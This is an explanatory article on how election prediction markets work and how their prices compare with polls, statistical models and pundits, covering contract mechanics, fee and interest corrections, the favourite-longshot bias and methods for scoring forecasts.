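# When betting markets forecast better than polls and pundits: the record since 1868

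## What a price, a poll, a model and a pundit each tell you

In a prediction market, or betting market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Elections are among the oldest subjects of these markets. Rhode and Strumpf (2008), in *Historical Political Futures Markets*, found odds quoted on the choice of a pope as early as 1503. Organised election markets grew up in the United States after the Civil War. Journalists now quote market prices as forecasts, alongside opinion polls, statistical models and expert judgement. These sources often seem to contradict one another, partly because people read them all as answers to the same question.

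In an invented race for governor, Adams faces Baker, and the vote is three weeks away. In a new poll, 51% of respondents choose Adams and 49% choose Baker. A statistical model, a published procedure for turning polls and other data into a probability of winning, gives Adams a 58% chance. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if Adams wins costs 66 cents. A television pundit calls the race "too close to call".

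The poll's 51% can't be compared directly with the model's 58% and the market's 66%, because it is a share of the vote and they are (roughly) probabilities of winning. A candidate who was certain to win by two points would have 51% of the vote and a 100% chance of winning. The pundit's remark contains no number and is consistent with any of the three. The only real disagreement is between the model and the market, and the result of this one race can't settle it, because both make Adams the favourite.

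### How a contract trades

The 66-cent contract is winner-take-all, which means it pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose Carla puts Adams's chance at 75% and offers to buy 100 contracts at 66 cents. Dev puts the chance at 55% and takes the other side, paying 34 cents each for contracts that pay $1 if Adams loses. The exchange holds Carla's $66 and Dev's $34. After the election, it applies the contract's written rules to decide whether the event happened, a step called resolution, and pays the whole $100 to one of them. They trade because they disagree about Adams's chance, so each expects a profit, 9 cents a contract for Carla and 11 cents for Dev.

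Carla and Dev don't have to find each other, because the exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). *The Orderbook*, a help page from Kalshi, one of the large American exchanges, gives an example in which the best bid for "Yes" is 71 cents and the lowest ask is 74. For "No", that means a bid of 26 cents and an ask of 29, since anyone willing to buy Yes at 71 cents is in effect selling No at 29. A trader who wants Yes immediately pays 74 cents, while one who can wait may bid 72, though no one may ever accept it. Only 5,010 contracts are on sale at 74 cents, so someone who wants 10,000 at once will pay more for the rest. A market's liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much.

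In this example, "the price" could mean 71, 74, the midpoint or the last trade, and fees and traders' habits add further distortions. Any of these can be read as a probability because traders buy contracts they think are underpriced. If traders with money to spare believe that a 66-cent contract has a 75% chance of paying, they keep buying, which pushes up the price, until it no longer looks cheap.

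The rules of the exchange also keep prices consistent with one another. *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research* (Berg, Forsythe and colleagues, 2003) explains how this works on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research and teaching. New contracts enter circulation only in bundles. A trader pays the exchange a fixed sum, $1 in a winner-take-all market, for one contract on each possible outcome, and can sell a complete bundle back for the same sum. If Adams contracts trade at 66 cents and Baker contracts at 38, anyone can buy a bundle for $1, sell the two contracts separately for $1.04 and keep 4 cents without risk. If the two prices add up to 97 cents, a trader can buy one of each, sell the bundle back to the exchange for $1 and keep 3 cents. These trades keep the total near $1, but they don't make the split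 between Adams and Baker correct.

Older markets quoted odds, which are easy to convert to prices. Odds of 10 to 1 against an event mean a bettor stakes 1 to win 10, equivalent to a price of 1/11, or about 9 cents on the dollar. Rhode and Strumpf report these odds on the proposition that the papal conclave of 1549, then about two months in, would never elect a pope.

A vote-share contract pays $1 multiplied by the candidate's share of the vote, so if Adams finishes with 51.3%, each Adams contract pays 51.3 cents. Its price is a forecast of that share. In the invented race, a vote-share contract might trade at 51 cents while the winner-take-all contract trades at 66, and the two prices would be consistent.

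Vote-share prices are the ones to compare with a poll. The shares have to add up to 100%, so the Iowa exchange either adds a contract for the rest of the field or counts only votes for the two major parties. Comparing a poll with a two-party price requires converting the poll to two-party shares as well. If a poll has Adams at 48%, Baker at 46% and the rest undecided, Adams's two-party share is 48 divided by 94, or 51.1%.

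### What a poll measures

A pollster asks a sample of likely voters how they would vote if the election were today. A betting market pays traders to answer a different question, which Berg and colleagues phrase as "Who will everyone vote for on election day?" A poll measures present opinion. People use it as a forecast because it is often the best measurement available, but it doesn't account for the date of the election or the chance of an upset.

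A poll's "margin of error" covers sampling error, which comes from chance in who is sampled. For a random sample of 1,000 voters who split almost evenly, each candidate's share has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000). Pollsters usually publish about twice that, or 3 points either way. The lead is less certain than either share, because each point that moves from Baker to Adams changes the lead by two. Adams's 2-point lead therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points from sampling alone.

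That margin leaves out many of the reasons a poll can differ from the result. Some people don't answer pollsters, and they may vote differently from those who do. The pollster also has to guess which respondents will turn out. Undecided voters eventually decide, others change their minds, and important news can break in three weeks.

A polling average combines recent polls, which reduces sampling error but not the errors that the polls share. Averaging ten independent polls of 1,000 people each brings the sampling error on the lead down to 1 point. But if all ten pollsters miss the same kind of voter, the average will miss them too. The average measures current support and doesn't give a probability of winning.

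### From a lead to a probability

To get a probability, a modeller has to assume how far the polls might be off. The usual assumption is that errors follow the normal distribution, the bell curve, and the calculation is then one line:

P(win) = Φ(lead ÷ σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the lead, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. Adams leads by 2 points in the polls. If σ is 4 points, her lead is half a standard deviation and her chance is about 69%. If σ is 8, the same polling lead is a quarter of a standard deviation and her chance is about 60%.

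The forecast depends heavily on σ, which is easy to underestimate. Someone who took ten polls and counted only their sampling error would use a σ of 1 point and give Adams a 98% chance on a 2-point lead. But if the polls also share an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance drops to 69%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so σ becomes √(1 + 16), about 4.1 points. With a single poll, σ would be about 5.1 points and the chance 65%, so under these assumptions the nine extra polls raise Adams's chance by four percentage points.

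The formula can also be solved for σ, which helps explain why the model and the market disagree. With a 2-point lead, a 58% chance implies a σ of about 10 points, while a price of 66 cents implies just under 5. Perhaps the modeller expects larger polling errors than the traders do. Or the modeller may have started from a smaller lead. Early leads tend to fade by election day, so many models shrink them toward a tie, which is called damping. A lead damped to 1 point, with a σ of 5, also gives 58%. Or traders may know something that isn't in any poll. The two headline numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it helps to look up how the model works before deciding that the market has "more" information.

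Published models are more elaborate, though at their core they still divide a lead by an uncertainty. They may weight polls by quality and age, and include data such as the state of the economy or which candidate is the incumbent. For a contest decided across many states or districts, the modeller typically simulates the election thousands of times and counts how often each side wins. The simulated errors have to be correlated, since polls that overstate a party in one state probably overstate it in neighbouring states too.

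A race rater, the professional version of the television pundit, sorts contests into categories such as "toss-up" or "leans Democratic". Raters can weigh things that are hard to include in a statistical model, such as a weak candidate or a campaign's private polling. But their labels are imprecise because they have no fixed probabilities. One rater might call a race with a 66% favourite a "toss-up" and another might put it under "leans", and neither would be wrong. An analyst can estimate a probability for each category afterwards by counting how often its favourites won.

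### Why a price might hold more than the polls do, and why it might not

Traders can use every poll and model, along with anything else they know. A county organiser who sees that Baker's volunteers have stopped turning up is at most one respondent in a poll, but in a market she can bet several hundred dollars on what she knows and move the price a little. If enough people with different information do this, the price combines what they know without anyone having to collect it. An early example is the conclave of 1549, when the Venetian ambassador observed that Roman merchants were very well informed about the state of the voting and that the cardinals' attendants inside were partners in their bets.

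Money also gives people a reason to be right and to act quickly. A price can move within minutes of a bad debate, whereas a pollster needs days to interview people about it.

Berg and colleagues name two conditions for a market price to forecast well. The traders must know enough between them to forecast the result, and the trading mechanism must bring that knowledge together. The first condition can easily fail. If traders know nothing beyond the published polls, the price is an informal model with an unpublished σ, and it will miss when the polls miss. There is some evidence that Iowa's traders knew more than this. Berg and colleagues cite work from 1992 which concluded that prices there did not follow poll results and, if anything, anticipated them. But Iowa was one small university market in its first years, and the finding may not hold in other markets.

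People also bet for reasons other than profit. Rhode and Strumpf describe how, in the early United States, a candidate's friends were expected to show support by publicly offering bets on him, so the bet was partly an advertisement. Modern traders have loyalties too, and Berg and colleagues report that typical Iowa traders were unrealistically optimistic about the candidates they preferred. The price can still be accurate if less partisan traders set it, but whether they do needs to be checked.

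The reward for being right can be tiny. The Iowa exchange typically capped each trader's investment at $500, and the average was less than $50. A trader who spends $50 on contracts priced at 66 cents when they are really worth 76 can expect to make about $7.60. Plenty of people would do the research for fun, but few would do it for that much money.

### Where people have traded

After the Civil War, American election betting became concentrated in New York. By Rhode and Strumpf's account, it moved from pool rooms to the Curb Market (an outdoor stock market) and uptown hotels, and finally to illegal bucket shops on Wall Street, where small investors bet on share prices. It largely disappeared around the Second World War, as scientific polling became established. In Britain, open, large-scale political betting began in 1963, when the bookmaker Ladbroke's took bets on the next Conservative leader.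 A bookmaker sets the odds himself, whereas customers on an exchange trade with each other. William Hill, whose bookmaking firm was Britain's largest, at times set odds too favourable to a candidate he supported.

| Venue | Period | Kind of market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street betting | After the Civil War to about the Second World War | Large private stakes, odds reported in newspapers |
| Iowa Electronic Markets | From 1988 | University exchange, small stakes, both contract types |
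| Betfair | From 2000 | British betting exchange |
| Intrade | Early 2000s to 2013 | Irish online exchange |
| PredictIt | From 2014 | American exchange, historically with low limits on stakes |
| Polymarket | From 2020 | International exchange in cryptocurrency; separate US exchange in dollars since the end of 2025 |
| Kalshi | From 2021 | Federally regulated US exchange |

The busiest Iowa vote-share market that Berg and colleagues list, on the 1992 presidential race, turned over $21,445. Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) gives a combined trading volume of $26.6 billion for Polymarket and Kalshi, about two-thirds of it on Kalshi. But Kalshi's lead comes from sports betting, so the total is a poor guide to how much money is traded in any one election market.

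As of December 2026, both companies run US exchanges overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket's international exchange remains legally closed to Americans. Federal appeals courts have split 2–1 on whether state gambling laws also apply to Kalshi's sports contracts. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects the Supreme Court to take up the question, perhaps this term.

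## Turning a price into a probability

The 66-cent price in the invented governor's race gives Adams roughly a 66% chance. To quote a more exact probability, a reader has to choose which price to use, allow for fees and the wait until payout, and check that the candidates' prices add up to about $1. The reader also has to consider how often contracts at that price have paid in the past. Most of these corrections are small three weeks before an ordinary election, but for a very cheap contract, or one that pays in two years, they can amount to most of the price.

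### Spreads, fees and totals above 100%

The number on an exchange's front page is often the price of the last trade, which may be out of date. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of Kalshi's prices, gives an example from May 2025, six days before US inflation figures came out. The last trade put the chance of monthly inflation above 0.3% at 28%. The highest bid was also 28 cents, but anyone who wanted to buy Yes had to pay 32. The midpoint, 30%, is a better single estimate, and a range of 28% to 32% is better still.

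Fees also make the price a less exact guide to the probability. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged only "takers", who accept a standing offer. It has since begun charging "makers", who post the offers, too. The taker's fee per contract, in dollars, was 0.07 × P × (1 − P), where P is the price. At 66 cents that is 1.6 cents, so a trader who took a Yes offer needed Adams's chance to be above 67.6% to profit, and one who took No at 34 cents needed it to be below 64.4%. A trader who put the chance at 67% had no reason to take either offer, so her opinion did not move the price. On a 5-cent contract the fee was a third of a cent, but that is almost 7% of the price.

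In a race with several candidates, each usually has a separate Yes/No contract, and the Yes prices can add up to more than $1. Suppose four candidates in a primary are priced at 52, 31, 14 and 9 cents, which adds up to $1.06. Exactly one will win, so their probabilities must total 100%. On the Iowa exchange, a trader could buy a bundle of all the contracts for $1 and sell them separately. With separate Yes/No contracts, a trader can do the equivalent by buying No on all four candidates for $2.94. Three of the four contracts must pay $1 each, so the trader makes 6 cents, or 2%, before fees. If the primary is a year away, a savings account may well pay more, so the prices can stay at a total of $1.06.

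The usual correction is to divide each price by the total, which gives 49%, 29%, 13% and 8.5%. That assumes all four prices are too high in the same proportion. If outsiders' prices are the most inflated, as some of the evidence below suggests, the favourite should lose less than three points and the outsiders should lose more than they do under this method. It also helps to check first whether two contracts can pay at once, as with "inflation above 0.2%" and "inflation above 0.3%", because their prices then need not total 100.

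### Money tied up until the event

A contract pays nothing until it resolves. Suppose savings earn 4% a year and a contract pays $1 if an event two years away happens. If the event is 97% likely, the expected payout is 97 cents, but a buyer who could leave the money in savings should pay at most 0.97 ÷ 1.04², or about 90 cents. A reader who treated that price as a probability would underestimate the event's chances by seven points.

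The wait can also keep prices too high. Say a contract on a 1% chance trades at 5 cents, again with two years to go. To sell it, a trader has to lock up the other 95 cents. She can expect to get back 99 cents, a gain of about 2% a year, and she runs a small risk of losing everything. The savings account pays 4%, so she doesn't sell, even though she knows the price is too high. The price would have to rise above 8.5 cents before she could expect to earn more by selling.

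Both examples come from the same shortfall. The buyer and the seller together put up $1 now, and in two years one of them gets $1, which at 4% is worth only 92.5 cents today. Somebody has to bear the missing 7.5 cents, and the price alone doesn't reveal who. If interest multiplies savings by G over the life of the contract, then neither side has a trade that beats the savings account as long as the true probability lies between these limits:

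lower limit = 1 − (1 − price) × G

upper limit = price × G

Over two years at 4%, G is 1.0816, so a 90-cent price is consistent with a probability anywhere from 89% to 97%. Over three weeks, G is about 1.002, and the range for Adams's 66-cent price is less than a quarter of a percentage point wide. Readers can ignore the effect of time on most election prices in the last few months of a campaign, but not on the price of a contract for the presidential election after next.

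Interest on open positions reduces the problem. Kalshi began paying it in 2024, on open positions as well as idle cash, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding positions in selected long-dated markets. If the exchange pays the same 4% as the savings account, the discount disappears. The contract on the 97% event can then trade at 97 cents, and the seller of the overpriced longshot earns about 6% a year instead of 2%. If the exchange pays 3%, a one-point gap remains, and the 97% contract is worth about 95 cents to a buyer. The rate to use in the formula is therefore the savings rate minus the rate paid on that particular contract. Exchanges can change these terms, so the rate needs checking on the day.

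### Is the price the traders' average belief?

Economists disagree about what a price measures even when nobody has to wait for the money. Bürgi and colleagues summarise the dispute, which began with a model that Charles Manski published in 2006. In the model, traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have on whichever side they think is underpriced.

Suppose 100 such traders have $100 each. Sixty-six of them put Adams's chance at 70% and the other 34 put it at 20%, so the average belief is 53%. At a price of 66 cents, the optimists spend $6,600 on 10,000 Yes contracts and the pessimists spend $3,400 on 10,000 No contracts. Supply matches demand, so the price stays at 66 cents, 13 points above the average belief. It would be the same if the optimists were certain that Adams would win, or if the pessimists gave her no chance, because everyone is already betting the maximum.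 In Manski's model, a price of p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p², so at 66 cents the average could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

Gjerstad (2004) and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) assumed more cautious traders, who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. These traders bet more when the price is further from their own estimate, and keep some money back unless they are certain. With the same 100 traders, the price settles at 53 cents, which is exactly their average belief. Each optimist spends about $36 on Yes and each pessimist about $62 on No, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts are again equal.

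Whether the price exactly matches the average belief depends on how people size their bets. The match fails for every other utility function in the same standard family (He and Treich 2017), and it also fails if the optimists are richer. This dispute matters little for forecasting, because the traders' average belief might be wrong too. A forecaster needs to know how often contracts priced at 66 cents pay out.

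### The favourite-longshot bias

In many betting markets, cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply, and expensive ones pay out more often. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias and usually measure it by the buyer's return, which can make small pricing errors look large. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time. Its price is only two percentage points too high, but the buyer loses 40% on average. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time is priced three points too low, and its buyer gains only about 3% on average.

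In an early result, Page and Clemen (2013) tied the bias to the horizon, the time between the forecast and the event. On Intrade, they found it in contracts with well over ten days to run, but found no significant error close to the end. They showed that the time discount could explain this pattern. Berg and Rietz (2019) found no such bias on the Iowa exchange. These studies aren't the whole record, so a reader can't simply correct long-dated prices for interest and trust the rest.

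Kalshi's prices don't fit this account. Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 contracts from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. They used only prices from the last ten days before each market closed, when interest is negligible. The bias appeared at every horizon, including the last day. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Takers lost 31% on the average contract, compared with 10% for makers. Heavier trading didn't remove the bias, though the bias was somewhat weaker in 2025.

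The most useful result for correcting a price is a straight line fitted to the errors on Yes contracts. It gives a 5-cent contract a 3.4% chance of paying, a 66-cent contract 66.5% and a 95-cent contract 96.5%, so prices in the middle need almost no correction.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) finds much larger errors in political markets. Le studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and estimated a slope, b, that relates prices to outcomes for each subject and time to resolution. The corrected odds are the market odds raised to the power b, if we ignore a second term for any general tilt toward Yes or No. A 70-cent price means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. For political contracts on Kalshi a few days before resolution, b is 1.83, so the corrected odds are about 4.7 to 1, a probability of roughly 83%. A slope of 1 would leave the price unchanged, and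 a slope below 1 would pull it toward 50%.

The table applies Le's Kalshi slopes to a 70-cent price.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 to 7 days | Over a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

More than a month before the event, favourites in all four subjects were underpriced, as Page and Clemen would have predicted. Closer to the event, sports and cryptocurrency prices were nearly right, political favourites were still underpriced, and weather favourites were overpriced. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found the same reversal for weather on another exchange. In markets on a day's maximum temperature, longshots were overpriced mainly long before the outcome,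 and favourites mainly in the last 12 hours, when the error was nearly ten times as large.

The two Kalshi studies imply different probabilities for Adams. With three weeks to go, Le's political slope converts her price of 66 cents to 77%. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to political contracts alone converts it to 65.5%, although that line is imprecise and covers only the last ten days. The results differ partly because Le weights prices by the number of contracts traded, so a few enormous election markets dominate. Counting every trade equally lowers the political slope by 0.33 on average. The number of trades also overstates the strength of the evidence, because thousands of trades can depend on a single result. Le's political data on Kalshi come from only about 850 events. For governors' races, the slope ranges from 1.19 to 4.02 depending on the horizon, which would convert 66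 cents to anything from 69% to 94%. Raising Adams's probability two or three points above her price seems defensible, but 77% relies far too heavily on the results of a handful of past elections.

Polymarket's record depends just as much on the method of counting. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades there between November 2022 and March 2026. It counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and calculated what each would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight and 19.3% when every dollar did, though the margin of error for the second figure included zero. But they made 4.1% when related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, were grouped and each group had equal weight. Longshots tended to do worse in events with many contracts,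 and worse still in the events that attracted the most longshot money.

Politics shows the classic pattern more clearly than most subjects. Political longshots on Polymarket lost 16% with contracts weighted equally and 46% with dollars weighted equally, while favourites at 90 cents or more earned between 1.0% and 1.4%. Sports did not show the pattern. Even the large losses correspond to small errors in probability. Across all subjects, with purchases pooled, longshots paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and favourites 0.82 points more often. Errors of this size would ruin a habitual buyer of longshots. They barely affect a quoted chance of 95%, but they matter more in a report that an outsider's chance has "doubled" from 2% to 4%.

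Nobody has settled why the bias exists. The time discount must contribute at long horizons, but it can't explain errors on the last day. Fees aren't a sufficient explanation either, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses in markets without reported fees. They also found these losses among experienced traders, and in events where sellers can lock up less money by using one deposit to back bets against several candidates. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce Kalshi's pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Such a mistake would therefore be enough to produce the pattern, but other causes could produce it too.

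### Calibration across whole platforms

A market is calibrated if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other price. The broadest test so far, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. It covers about a million contracts and questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold (where people bet play money) and Metaculus (a forecasting site without trading). Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their summary, in which they call the forecasts "overall highly calibrated" but add that some "highly consequential areas" showed systematic errors in one direction or the other. This is compatible with everything above, because errors in politics and weather can cancel each other in a pooled sample, or be hidden by a much larger number of sports and cryptocurrency contracts.

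A market can also be perfectly calibrated and still provide no information about who will win. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) gives the example of a market that assigns every team a 50% chance in every game, which is perfectly calibrated because half of all teams win.

In August 2026, Kalshi published a study of its own markets, using public data from its launch to the middle of 2026 (Hoffman, 2026, *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*). The sample was 2.24 million resolved markets (Srinivasan, 2026, *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*). The company's researchers measured the prices' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where zero is perfect. The score was about 0.09 three months before closing and 0.02 just before closing. Prices were most accurate for elections and economic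 indicators, and less accurate for sports and for markets on which words Donald Trump would say.

How impressive those scores are depends on how difficult the questions were. A set of contracts priced at 2 cents, of which 2% pay out, also scores 0.02, and a set priced at 10 cents, of which 10% pay out, scores 0.09. Many of Kalshi's contracts are this easy to forecast. In the sample that Bürgi and colleagues collected, two-thirds of the prices were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more. The company also has an interest in the result. Its figures are good evidence that Kalshi's prices aren't wildly wrong, but only weak evidence of their accuracy in a close race for governor.

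A less favourable analysis of betting markets circulated in the last days of October, just before the midterms. According to El-Balad's *Betting Markets Overrate Favorites in Midterm Election Predictions* (2026), bettors had been too confident in favoured candidates in competitive primaries, the opposite of the favourite-longshot bias. The only pointer to the original analysis is a subheading that credits NBC News. El-Balad's article gives no figures, doesn't name the primaries and doesn't explain how they were judged competitive.

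That last omission could matter a great deal. Suppose 100 favourites are priced at 90 cents and 90 of them win. An analyst then keeps only the contests that turned out close, which include all 10 upsets and 20 of the wins. The favourites won only 67% of those 30 races, although every price was right. If the analyst had chosen the competitive races beforehand, for instance from polls, the same result would be evidence of overconfidence.

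Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, avoided the problem by looking at every 2026 primary with a market on Kalshi or Polymarket. He found that prices were well calibrated and that the usual bias toward overpricing longshots was small. His result deserves more weight for now because he describes his sample and El-Balad's article doesn't. It doesn't rule out overconfidence in hard-fought primaries, which a large number of easy ones could hide.

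The best-known upset of the season was in Wisconsin in August, when Francesca Hong lost the Democratic primary for governor after contracts on her winning had traded at around 95 cents. Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket deleted a post giving her a 96% chance, and that one of Kalshi's founders replied to critics that "5% is not 0%". The founder was right, because among 40 independent favourites at 95 cents, two should lose on average, and the chance that all 40 win is about 13%. But the same defence could be made of any single miss, so it isn't evidence that the market was accurate.

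R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) notes that, after the November midterms, both exchanges announced that their favourites had won 98% of races. If those favourites traded at an average of 98 cents, the prices were right on average. An average of 93 cents would mean the markets were underconfident, and 99.5 cents would mean they were overconfident. Without the average price, the 98% mostly reflects how many American elections are one-sided.

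## Scoring a market against its rivals

The day after the 2026 midterms, *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reported that markets had "largely outperformed late polls" in picking the winners of several key races. The weekend before, a Wall Street Journal story had argued nearly the opposite, citing results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that went against market forecasts, according to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). Both could be right about the races they mention. To judge such claims, a reader needs to know how the writer scored the forecasts, which races were included and when each forecast was made.

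### Five measures, tried on five races

The table adds four invented races to the one between Adams and Baker. It gives each candidate's lead in the polling average, the lead implied by a vote-share contract, the chance of winning according to a statistical model and a winner-take-all market, and the result.

| Candidate | Polling lead | Vote-share market lead | Model | Market | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
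| Adams | +2 | +2 | 58% | 66% | Won by 4 |
| Clark | +8 | +10 | 80% | 92% | Won by 13 |
| Evans | +1 | −1 | 54% | 45% | Won by 1 |
| Grant | −5 | −7 | 30% | 15% | Lost by 9 |
| Hayes | +3 | +2 | 62% | 60% | Lost by 1 |

The hit rate is the share of races in which the forecaster's favourite won. The polls and the model each got four out of five, and the market got three. The whole difference comes from Evans, who won by one point and whose chances the model and the market put only nine points apart. The hit rate also ignores confidence, so a forecaster who gave Clark 51% would get as much credit as one who gave her 92%. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) calls it perhaps the most interesting measure while a forecast is running, but the crudest for judging probabilities. Prices on the Iowa exchange came closer to the result than polls did 74% of the time,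 but that well-known figure is a similar count and ignores how much closer they came.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast and result, ignoring the direction of the miss. For the leads in the table, it is 3.0 points for the polls and 2.4 for the vote-share market. It does not measure whether a forecast had the right winner. The vote-share market had the wrong candidate ahead in the Evans race but missed by only 2 points, while the polls had the right candidate ahead in the Clark race but missed by 5.

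Mean absolute error is a bad measure of probability forecasts because it rewards exaggeration. If a candidate's true chance of winning is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected error of 0.48, while one who says 100% has an expected error of only 0.40.

The Brier score avoids this by squaring the errors, so lower scores are better. Adams won, so the market's 66% forecast scores (0.66 − 1)², or about 0.12. Averaged over the five races, the market scores 0.161 and the model 0.180, while giving every candidate 50% would score 0.25. The market does better than the model despite picking fewer winners, because it was more confident about Adams, Clark and Grant and only slightly wrong about Evans.

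If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the race, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability. It is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

The log score also rewards honesty. For each race, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is again better. The market averages 0.475 and the model 0.542, while giving every candidate a 50% chance would score 0.693. The main difference from the Brier score is that the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. When a 95% favourite loses, the Brier score for that race is 0.90 and the log score is 3.0. At 99% they are 0.98 and 4.6. At 100% the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite,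 so a single failed forecast at 100% makes the forecaster's average permanently infinite.

Calibration is hard to test on five races, which are too few to compare forecasts with results at each level of probability. A rough check is to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of wins. The market's probabilities add up to 2.78 expected wins and the model's to 2.84, and three of the five candidates won. Calibration measures only whether the overall level of confidence is right, so a forecaster who gave all five candidates 60% would pass this check perfectly, with exactly three expected wins, despite a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than guessing.

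### What makes a comparison fair

A market and its rival have to be scored on forecasts of the same event. In 2016, national polls showed Hillary Clinton ahead, and she won more votes than Donald Trump. Her defeat in the Electoral College counts against a market that made her the favourite to become president, but not against those polls.

The forecasts being compared also have to date from the same moment. A price from the night before an election can reflect a poll from the previous week, so it should be more accurate than that poll. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the 2026 midterms, which found that markets did no better than forecasting models for most of the race but did better near election day, "as forecasts and polling became stale". Scoring only the final forecasts will therefore make the markets look better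 than scoring the whole campaign would.

The forecasts must also be the same kind of quantity. To compare a poll with a winner-take-all price, the analyst has to convert the poll's lead into a probability, which requires choosing σ, the likely size of the error in that lead. If the polls then score worse than the market, the choice of σ may be the reason.

The analyst should choose the contests and the measures before the results are in, then count every contest. Otherwise, "several key races" or three surprises from three countries could be picked to suit the conclusion. Before the 2012 presidential election, for example, Princeton Election Consortium's *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge* proposed five benchmarks for scoring poll-based forecasts, economic models, mixed models, the Intrade market and pundits.

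Missing forecasts need a rule as well. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* gives a state with no polls a 50% chance and keeps it in the score. Dropping that state for both sides would also be fair, but dropping it only for the side without a forecast would not.

Repeated forecasts of one event can make a small sample look large. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) scored a model and a market on 13 battleground states for 216 days of the 2020 campaign. That makes 2,808 forecasts each but only 13 outcomes, and the paper warns readers not to treat the comparison as definitive. After the 2026 midterms, Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reported that his site's model had beaten Kalshi on control of each chamber on all 95 days from the start of August. Those 190 daily wins rest on only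 two outcomes. The model gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did on every one of those days, so their winning both chambers meant that it scored better on all of them.

### How little one election can prove

Suppose a market gives an event a 60% chance, a model gives it 50%, and it happens. That result was 1.2 times as likely under the market's forecast as under the model's (60 ÷ 50). Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the market's about a 55% chance of being the right one. If the event hadn't happened, the evidence would have favoured the model by 50 to 40, or 1.25 to 1.

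Forecasters make claims on evidence this thin. FiftyPlusOne describes the 2024 model at FiveThirtyEight, where Morris used to work, as "better calibrated than prediction markets" on whether Trump would win the popular vote. The model gave him about a 30% chance and the markets about 25%. His win favours the model by 1.2 to 1.

For each contest, the probability one forecaster gave to the actual result can be divided by the probability the other gave. If the contests are independent, these ratios can be multiplied together, and the logarithm of the combined ratio is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores. Across the five invented races, the combined ratio favours the market by about 1.4 to 1.

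With the Brier score, it is possible to work out how many contests a convincing verdict needs. Assume that the market's 60% is the true chance every time and that the model always says 50%. When the event happens, the model's score is worse by 0.25 − 0.16, or 0.09. When it doesn't, the market's score is worse by 0.36 − 0.25, or 0.11. The market's expected advantage is

0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01

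But the gap in each contest is either +0.09 or −0.11, so its standard deviation is about 0.098, nearly ten times the advantage.

Averaging over n contests divides the standard deviation by √n, and the result is called the standard error. By convention, analysts want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out luck. Here that takes (2 × 0.098 ÷ 0.01)², or about 380, independent contests. With that many, the market still has only a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, because luck will push its measured advantage below 0.01 about half the time. After 100 contests, the model still has an 18% chance of being level or ahead, although it is wrong every time.

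The number of contests needed depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are. If the model gave 40% instead of 50%, 96 contests would be enough, but at 55% it would take more than 1,500. Small samples are therefore unreliable. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored 16 races, and the result in Alaska alone could move either side's score by more than the gap between them.

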